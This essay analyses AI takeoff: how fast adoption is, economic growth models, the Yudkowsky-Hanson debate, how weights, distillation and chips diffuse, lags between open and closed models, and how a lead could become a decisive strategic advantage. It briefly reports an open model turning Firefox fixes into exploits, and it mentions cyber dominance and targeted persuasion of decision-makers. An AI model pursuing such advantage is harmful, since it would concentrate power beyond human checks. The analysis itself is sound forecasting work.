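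Chatbots have spread much faster than electricity did. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, about 40% of American adults used generative AI. In 1899, 17 years after the Pearl Street power station opened, only about 3% of American homes had electric light. The obvious reason is that people already had phones and internet connections, whereas houses had to be wired for electricity.

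Narayanan accepts the 40% adoption figure but points out that this use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The 40% includes people who use a chatbot rarely, such as once a month for a recipe. The correction is fair, but it is two years old and predates the widespread use of agents.

Programmers went from trying AI to relying on it within a few years. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier that recognises AI-written code to analyse the work of 170,000 developers, and estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found that developers adopted coding agents very quickly in the first half of 2025. So people can adopt AI quickly and use it heavily when it does the job well, its mistakes are easy to catch, and no regulator has to approve it.

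This suggests that part of today's slow adoption elsewhere reflects what AI can't yet do, as the faster view predicts. But programming has fewer obstacles than most work, and even there the gains shrink by the time the product is finished. Adoption will probably take a few years in digital work with quick feedback and decades in fields such as medicine, with most of the economy in between.

*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. This is logically correct, because electricity could not learn to design its own applications, and a technology that could would eventually depart from the pattern of past technologies. But the reply gives little indication of when that would happen, so it doesn't undermine the case for a slow start.

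### Fast growth without a software explosion

Some economists and AI researchers expect very fast economic growth even if software never enters a runaway loop of self-improvement. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues that the largest effects will come from AI doing ordinary jobs. They call this a "general automation explosion".

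They start by arguing that formal research produced little of past growth. US labour productivity grew about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and they attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of that to research and development. Around half came from giving workers more and better equipment, and the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They argue that if AI can replace both, replacing labour in general is worth more.

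Growth could then accelerate because an economy can build AI labour. Suppose machines have a weight of 0.4 in production and people a weight of 0.6. Doubling the machines but not the people raises output by only about a third. If AI and robots can do all the work, doubling the machines doubles the labour too, so output doubles. The economy can reinvest that output in more machines without the usual decline in returns. With learning on the job and other improvements as well, growth speeds up.

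Erdil and Barnett think growth might reach ten times today's rate or more. At ten times the recent 3%, world output would double every 2.6 years. They expect most AI progress to come from more computing power, so this growth doesn't require AI to discover better algorithms at an ever-increasing pace. They consider a software-only explosion unlikely, partly because the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. If the elasticity between researchers and experiments is that low, they calculate that a software loop would fade before making software ten times as efficient.

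Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) turns a similar idea into a model that users can run with their own assumptions. Investment buys chips and pays for research, which together increase effective computing power. That computing power determines how many tasks AI can do and how much AI labour is available for each. Automation raises output, part of which goes back into AI. Several factors slow growth in the model, such as the cost of expanding production quickly, tasks that improve slowly and limits on energy. Users can also choose whether workers who lose their jobs to AI move to other tasks or leave the workforce permanently.

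GATE's economy probably adapts too smoothly because a single planner decides how much everyone saves and invests, and in the basic version that planner knows the future. Real investors don't know when AI will be able to do a given job, and may wait to find out. An optional setting adds this uncertainty, which Epoch AI expects to lower investment and slow automation. GATE also calculates automation from computing power alone. It leaves out the availability of data, and there is no obvious way to include the kind of delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

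GATE and the Erdil and Barnett argument belong to a larger group of growth models. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that many models predict growth of 20% a year or more once AI can do every task. Jones and Tonetti, whose model gives a large role to weak links, find that automation would make output only 19% higher by 2060 than it would be otherwise, or about half a percentage point of extra growth a year. The two results are mostly about different things, because the first describes an economy after full automation and the second describes how long the economy takes to get close to it.

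Erdil and Barnett also predict that AI will take over a large share of ordinary work before it can do all of research. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others involved work such as handling tissue samples or planning long studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of these tasks, it will already be able to do most other jobs.

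This prediction looks weaker now than when they made it in 2025. AI research involves little physical lab work, such as handling tissue samples, and automation has so far gone further inside AI companies than in the wider economy. That doesn't refute the argument about growth, which depends on AI eventually doing most work, not on which work it automates first.

The pace would still depend on adoption. Erdil and Barnett advise people to plan for AI taking over jobs across several years or even decades. Without a software explosion, an economy could still transform in as little as ten or fifteen years, while a slow transition would take about as long as electrification did.

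The broad route would be hard to miss because firms can't automate a large share of ordinary jobs in secret, whereas a software explosion could begin inside one company before outsiders noticed. Erdil and Barnett expect several disruptive waves of job losses before growth becomes explosive, and they expect these to change public opinion about AI profoundly.

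## Whether the change stays local or spreads across the world

A company that started a software explosion in secret would at first be ahead of everyone else. How much this lead matters depends on how long other companies and countries take to get the same improvements. If they take years, one developer or country could pull far ahead (a local takeoff). If they take weeks, many would advance together (a global takeoff).

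### The Yudkowsky–Hanson debate

The best-known debate about whether the change would stay local took place between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated it again on stage in 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting "a fast, local increase in capability", by which he meant that one AI would become far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours. Hanson later described such a scenario as starting when a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, finds a big innovation in AI architecture and applies it to its own system (Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*).

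Hanson distrusted theories made specially for events nobody has seen. In *Test Near, Apply Far* (2008), he argued that people should show that an idea is useful on familiar things before applying it to distant ones. For his familiar case, he relied on economic growth, which usually comes from many people trading with and copying one another.

Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff depended on improvements not transferring easily between AI systems. In 2008, AI projects used very different designs. He argued in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* that two systems might both learn what an apple is but store the knowledge in forms the other couldn't read. A system could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to a system with different code, so each improvement, and everything that followed from it, would stay where it began. Systems that understood AI theory could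 adapt one another's improvements, but Yudkowsky thought takeoff would already have started by the time such systems existed.

Hanson's argument depended on the opposite premise, that developers would share enough for improvements to spread. He pointed out that new technologies usually appear in many incompatible styles and then settle on common standards. He also distinguished a system's architecture (its most important and least modular features) from its content (the many small pieces that developers can add or swap). If AI improves mainly by accumulating content that developers can share, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead. One project could get far ahead if a few architectural insights matter much more than content.

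Hanson (2006), in *Two draft papers*, set a stricter condition for a local takeoff. He argued that knowledge grows in the largest group that can share it, which in biology is the species and among people is everyone who can communicate and trade. People share ideas within their own heads far more easily than with others, but one person discovers so little that most innovation still comes from sharing between people. For one AI to outgrow the rest of the world, sharing inside it would have to be "vastly easier than external sharing".

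So far, Hanson has been more right than Yudkowsky about how easily improvements spread. Most leading language models are transformers, and developers can train one model on text written by another even if their internal designs differ. Yudkowsky thought AI systems would lack a common language like this. But Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be emulations of human brains, which Astral Codex Ten considers less likely now that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading.

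Hanson's point about how little one person can discover is also less reassuring now. Once AI reaches expert level, a company running millions of AI researchers could do a large share of the world's AI research. It could stay ahead with a smaller advantage in internal sharing than Hanson thought necessary.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes a simple model that helps show how large the outside community has to be. ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate all rivals.) Projects discover ideas and either share them or keep them secret, and the more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones. If every project keeps everything secret and doubles its ideas each year, a project with half as many ideas as the leader always stays one year behind, even though the gap in the number of ideas keeps growing.

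Suppose one project keeps its ideas secret while five others of the same size share everything, and no two projects discover the same idea. The secretive project can use the shared ideas as well as its own, so it stays ahead, but its lead levels off at 25% more ideas than the others have. If only two projects shared, it would end up with twice as many ideas as they have. If it had a single rival that published everything, its lead would grow without limit. Sharing among followers therefore limits a leader's lead only if the followers together do much more research than the leader.

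Yudkowsky also argued that even if AI systems shared improvements, people couldn't install them in their own brains. In an economy of rapidly improving AIs, people would be like a country that can't adopt any new technology. Takeoff could then be global among AI developers and still leave most people behind.

### How the enabling technologies spread

The algorithms behind AI spread through papers, gossip, job moves and reverse engineering. Once a company shows that something is possible, others put much more effort into reproducing it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, sometimes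 using several times less computing power.

Followers still have to work out which details matter and then train a new model, which can take three months. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have to do research even when they can copy. Leading companies also read what their followers publish, and can use those ideas with more computing power.

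Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without training it again. Once a developer publishes them, they can spread around the world within hours, and nobody can recall them. The model may still be hard to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*), far too many for a home computer. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less.

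Developers can keep weights secret, which is the main obstacle to their spread, but company policies change. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, and Meta has since moved towards closed ones. Baidu moved from closed models towards open ones after the success of DeepSeek's open model R1. Thieves could also take unpublished weights, in which case the leading developer's security would matter more than its release policy.

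Followers can learn from a model without its weights by training their own models on its answers, which is loosely called distillation. Epoch AI estimates that distillation could cut the computing power followers need several-fold, though the evidence is patchy. It needs little data, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. The results are worse for small models. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, a US mathematics competition, while distilled versions scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, so a leader can block it by not releasing that model.

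Chips are much harder to spread because each one has to be manufactured. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though Chinese developers can get around the restrictions by smuggling chips or renting them through cloud services. Epoch AI nevertheless thought in April 2026 that the overall gap between the two countries probably wouldn't narrow much for two or three years, because of the export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. It was much less certain about the longer term.

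Export controls don't stop followers from copying software, but they limit what followers can do with it. Suppose a country with a tenth of the leader's chips steals the weights of the leader's best model. Its AI researchers would be as capable as the leader's, but it could run only a tenth as many of them and a tenth as many experiments. The theft would remove the leader's advantage in software, but the leader would immediately start to rebuild it. A shortage of chips also encourages followers to invent more efficient methods, as DeepSeek has done, but leaders can adopt those methods too.

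Data centres and electricity depend more on local conditions. American companies are building data centres that will each cost tens of billions of dollars and contain millions of AI chips. Waiting for a grid connection can delay these projects by years. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it is limited more by chips than by power. Many smaller countries lack both. They can rent computing power from abroad, but the supplier or its government could cut them off.

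People take their knowledge with them as soon as they change jobs. The obstacles to moving are mostly pay, immigration rules and where people want to live. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI suspects the pay gap is one reason most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

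Automating AI research could reduce how much knowledge leaks when employees change jobs. Today, a researcher who leaves a company may know why its latest model works. If AI systems make most of the discoveries, and make them faster than people can study them, departing employees may understand only a small share of them.

### How far behind followers are

Epoch AI measured the lag between open-weight and closed models for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open model available that day and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up with.

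The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). Epoch AI compares this with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so a gap of four months is probably near the low end.

The table gives several estimates of the lag. The last is from scaling01, and the rest are from Epoch AI.

| Comparison | Period | Lag |
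| --- | --- | --- |
| Open models behind closed ones | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open models behind closed ones | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open models behind closed ones on a furniture-assembly test | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open models behind closed ones on cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
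| Kimi K3 behind the best American models | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

Open models also tend to fall further behind on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a lag of four months on public tests would be close to eight. Some of the difference may be spurious, because private testers often run open models through outside services, which may not run them as well as their developers would.

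Followers have become much more useful in practice, though. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, while GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A follower can compete for any work that a model slightly weaker than the best can do.

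Capability has spread to China within months, but the United States has developed every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023. Epoch AI guesses that the capability gap has stayed fairly steady because the overall compute gap hasn't changed much. The evidence for this is thin, because good data exist for training compute but not for companies' total compute budgets.

### What four months is worth

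A four-month lag matters more the faster leaders are progressing. If they are moving twice as fast as before, as METR estimates Anthropic is, the lag amounts to eight months of progress at the old pace. If they are moving ten times as fast, it amounts to 40 months.

To stay only four months behind a leader moving ten times as fast, followers must also speed up tenfold. They could do this if their AI becomes as useful for research as the leader's did, but four months later. If the leader speeds up suddenly, the gap grows from four to 40 months' worth of progress at the old pace over the following four months.

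If AI instead speeds up copying as much as it speeds up the leader's research, the lag shrinks as the pace rises. At ten times the old pace, the lag would be about 12 days, which is still worth four months of progress at the old pace. If followers don't speed up at all, they fall further behind every month. The table shows the leader's advantage after one year, in months of progress at the old pace.

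| Leader's pace | Lag stays at 4 months | Lag stays at 8 months | Lag shrinks as pace rises | Followers keep to the old pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 times | 8 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 times | 40 | 80 | 4 | 112 |

The outcome depends on why followers are behind. AI could greatly speed up the work of reading papers, testing guesses about a rival's methods and rewriting code. But it can't cut the lag to 12 days if a follower has to spend three months training a new model after each advance. If leaders move ten times as fast, that lag would equal at least 30 months of progress at the earlier pace.

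A shortage of chips would also make it harder for followers to speed up. Epoch AI calls the use of AI in AI research a "wildcard" because leading companies can run more copies of better AI researchers. The gap in capabilities could therefore widen even if the gap in computing power stays the same.

The gap would widen even more if progress kept accelerating. At the start of the earlier 17-month example, a four-month lag leaves the leader's software less than twice as good as the follower's. When the leader completes its ninth doubling, a follower still four months behind has completed only about four and a half, so the leader's software is more than 20 times as good.

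Most published figures would give little warning of this because they measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two are the same if the leader and follower keep improving at the same steady pace. But if the leader has spent four months improving at ten times the old pace, and the follower is only now reaching the level where the leader began, the follower is four months behind by the first measure. At the old pace, it would need 40 months to reach the leader's current level.

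scaling01 also tried to measure the forward-looking gap. On recent trends, Moonshot and its Chinese competitor Z.ai would match Claude Mythos Preview about 8.6 and 8.8 months after Anthropic launched it, which is well above the backward-looking estimate for Kimi K3. These forecasts rely on a converted score for Mythos Preview and on steep, uncertain trends. They are still the better kind of estimate for judging how long a lead will last.

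### Models that leaders keep to themselves

Public comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though possibly not the version the company launched on 7 April. Fable 5, which scores almost as high, came out in June, 15 weeks after staff gained that access. If delays like this are typical, followers are seven or eight months behind the leaders' internal models instead of four. If progress were ten times faster, a gap that long would equal more than six years of progress at the old pace.

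Keeping a model internal also makes it harder for outsiders to catch up, because they can't train on its answers and may not know which capabilities are worth trying to reproduce. But the company gives up revenue it may need to buy more chips. Anthropic finished several unreleased models between July and October, so leading companies already accept some delay. A company that expected self-sustaining acceleration would have more reason to hold models back, because using its chips for research might be worth more than selling access.

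### What a lead could achieve

A lead in software doesn't automatically give anyone control over the world. Four months is too short to build a chip plant or a large robot industry, even with AI that is years ahead of everyone else's. A leader that wanted a decisive advantage in that time would have to rely mostly on what already exists, such as other people's computers, factories and weapons.

Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. They also mention targeted persuasion of important decision-makers. Rivals who expected a state to gain a decisive lead might threaten or attack first, so even a lead that nobody planned to use could be dangerous. But they also note that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power, which work only while no one can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre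 everyone else.

A lead can also disappear if the leader reaches a limit. Suppose software can improve at most 500-fold on existing chips. A follower four months behind would reach the same limit four months later, and after that the two would differ mainly in how many chips they have. The lead would then last only months, unless the leader had used it to gain something harder to copy, such as most of the world's new chip production.

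### Lags between countries

Most important technologies have taken far longer than a few months to spread between countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies over the past two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread faster than older ones. The paper attributed at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in technology adoption.

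Shorter adoption lags did not make countries equally rich. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri separated the date when a technology arrives from how intensively people use it. A country with a few telephones in its capital counts as having adopted the telephone, even though few of its people can make a call. Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries had caught up considerably on arrival dates but fallen further behind on intensity of use. In their model, these two trends explain about 80% of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820.

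AI services can reach a country almost immediately because they run over existing networks. Someone with a phone in Nairobi can use a new model on the day of its release, without anyone in Kenya building a data centre. The exceptions are mostly political. In 2024, for instance, OpenAI blocked developers in China from connecting to its models. These services also don't reach the roughly one quarter of the world's people who still don't use the internet.

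The difference in depth is more likely to persist. An AI doctor can recommend a blood test, but a village clinic may have no laboratory to run it. An AI agronomist can tell a farmer which fertiliser to use, but the farmer still has to afford it and get it delivered. Businesses without digital records would have to create them before an AI agent could take over their accounts.

AI could widen the gap between countries even if they all adopt it at the same time, because it may do a larger share of the work in some economies than in others. Suppose two countries get the same AI on the same day, and it makes the tasks it does ten times as productive. Those tasks make up half of the first country's economy and a tenth of the second's. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, output rises about 3.2-fold in the first country and 1.26-fold in the second, so the first country's output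 relative to the second's rises about 2.5-fold.

History could be a poor guide to depth of use, however. Poor countries often make little use of technology because they lack engineers, doctors and managers, and AI could supply some of that expertise cheaply. It could help a small utility plan its grid or let a nurse do work that used to require a specialist. If a shortage of skill was the main obstacle, depth of use could converge between rich and poor countries for the first time in two centuries. AI would help less if these countries mainly lacked equipment, roads and money, at least until robots and other machines became cheap.

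A country that uses AI heavily also may not get a large share of the gains. If it rents its AI workers from a foreign company, it pays for every hour they work, and the company can raise the price or withdraw the service. Open models protect users against this, because a local firm can run them without anyone's permission. But the firm still needs chips, and an open model may be several months behind the best closed one.

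### Four combinations

The loop may or may not be strong enough to sustain its own acceleration, and its results may spread quickly or slowly. The table shows what a leading country and a lagging country would see under each combination.

| Loop and diffusion | Leading country | Lagging country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong loop, fast diffusion | AI far exceeds experts within months or a few years, and rivals soon have it too | Very capable AI arrives early, but industry can't absorb it as quickly |
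| Strong loop, slow diffusion | One or a few developers hold AI that is years ahead | Little changes at first, then the country depends on whoever controls the best AI |
| Weak loop, fast diffusion | AI improves steadily, and competition keeps prices low | Cheap AI arrives early, and gains depend on how deeply people use it |
| Weak loop, slow diffusion | Gains build up over decades as firms reorganise | AI arrives late or stays shallow, and the income gap gradually widens |

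If the self-improvement loop is strong but its gains spread slowly, the result is closest to what Yudkowsky feared, though the leader would probably be a company with an enormous stock of chips instead of a small team. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that whoever has the first very capable AI in a sudden takeoff controls the process, and their decisions could be right or disastrous. In a gradual takeoff, he writes, nobody is in charge, and the outcome depends on the usual competition among governments and companies.

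Fast diffusion prevents anyone from monopolising AI, but it also gives more people access to dangerous capabilities. According to a report in Epoch AI's list, the open model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per release. If the self-improvement loop is strong, this kind of access could spread much faster than hospitals or software companies can prepare.

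With a weak loop, countries have more time to respond. A four-month lag still amounts to only four to eight months of progress, and a lagging country can buy or copy most of what it needs. Its main problem is getting people and businesses to use the technology intensively after it arrives, which is the problem Comin and Mestieri identified. This scenario is closest to Hanson's view, in which many competing developers improve AI together.

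Diffusion could slow down as the loop gets stronger. Developers have published or sold access to many of their best models while progress has depended on revenue and human researchers. If AI research starts to accelerate by itself, they will have more to gain from keeping their best models private, and governments will have more reason to restrict them. Each month of delay would also give the leading developers a larger advantage than it does now.
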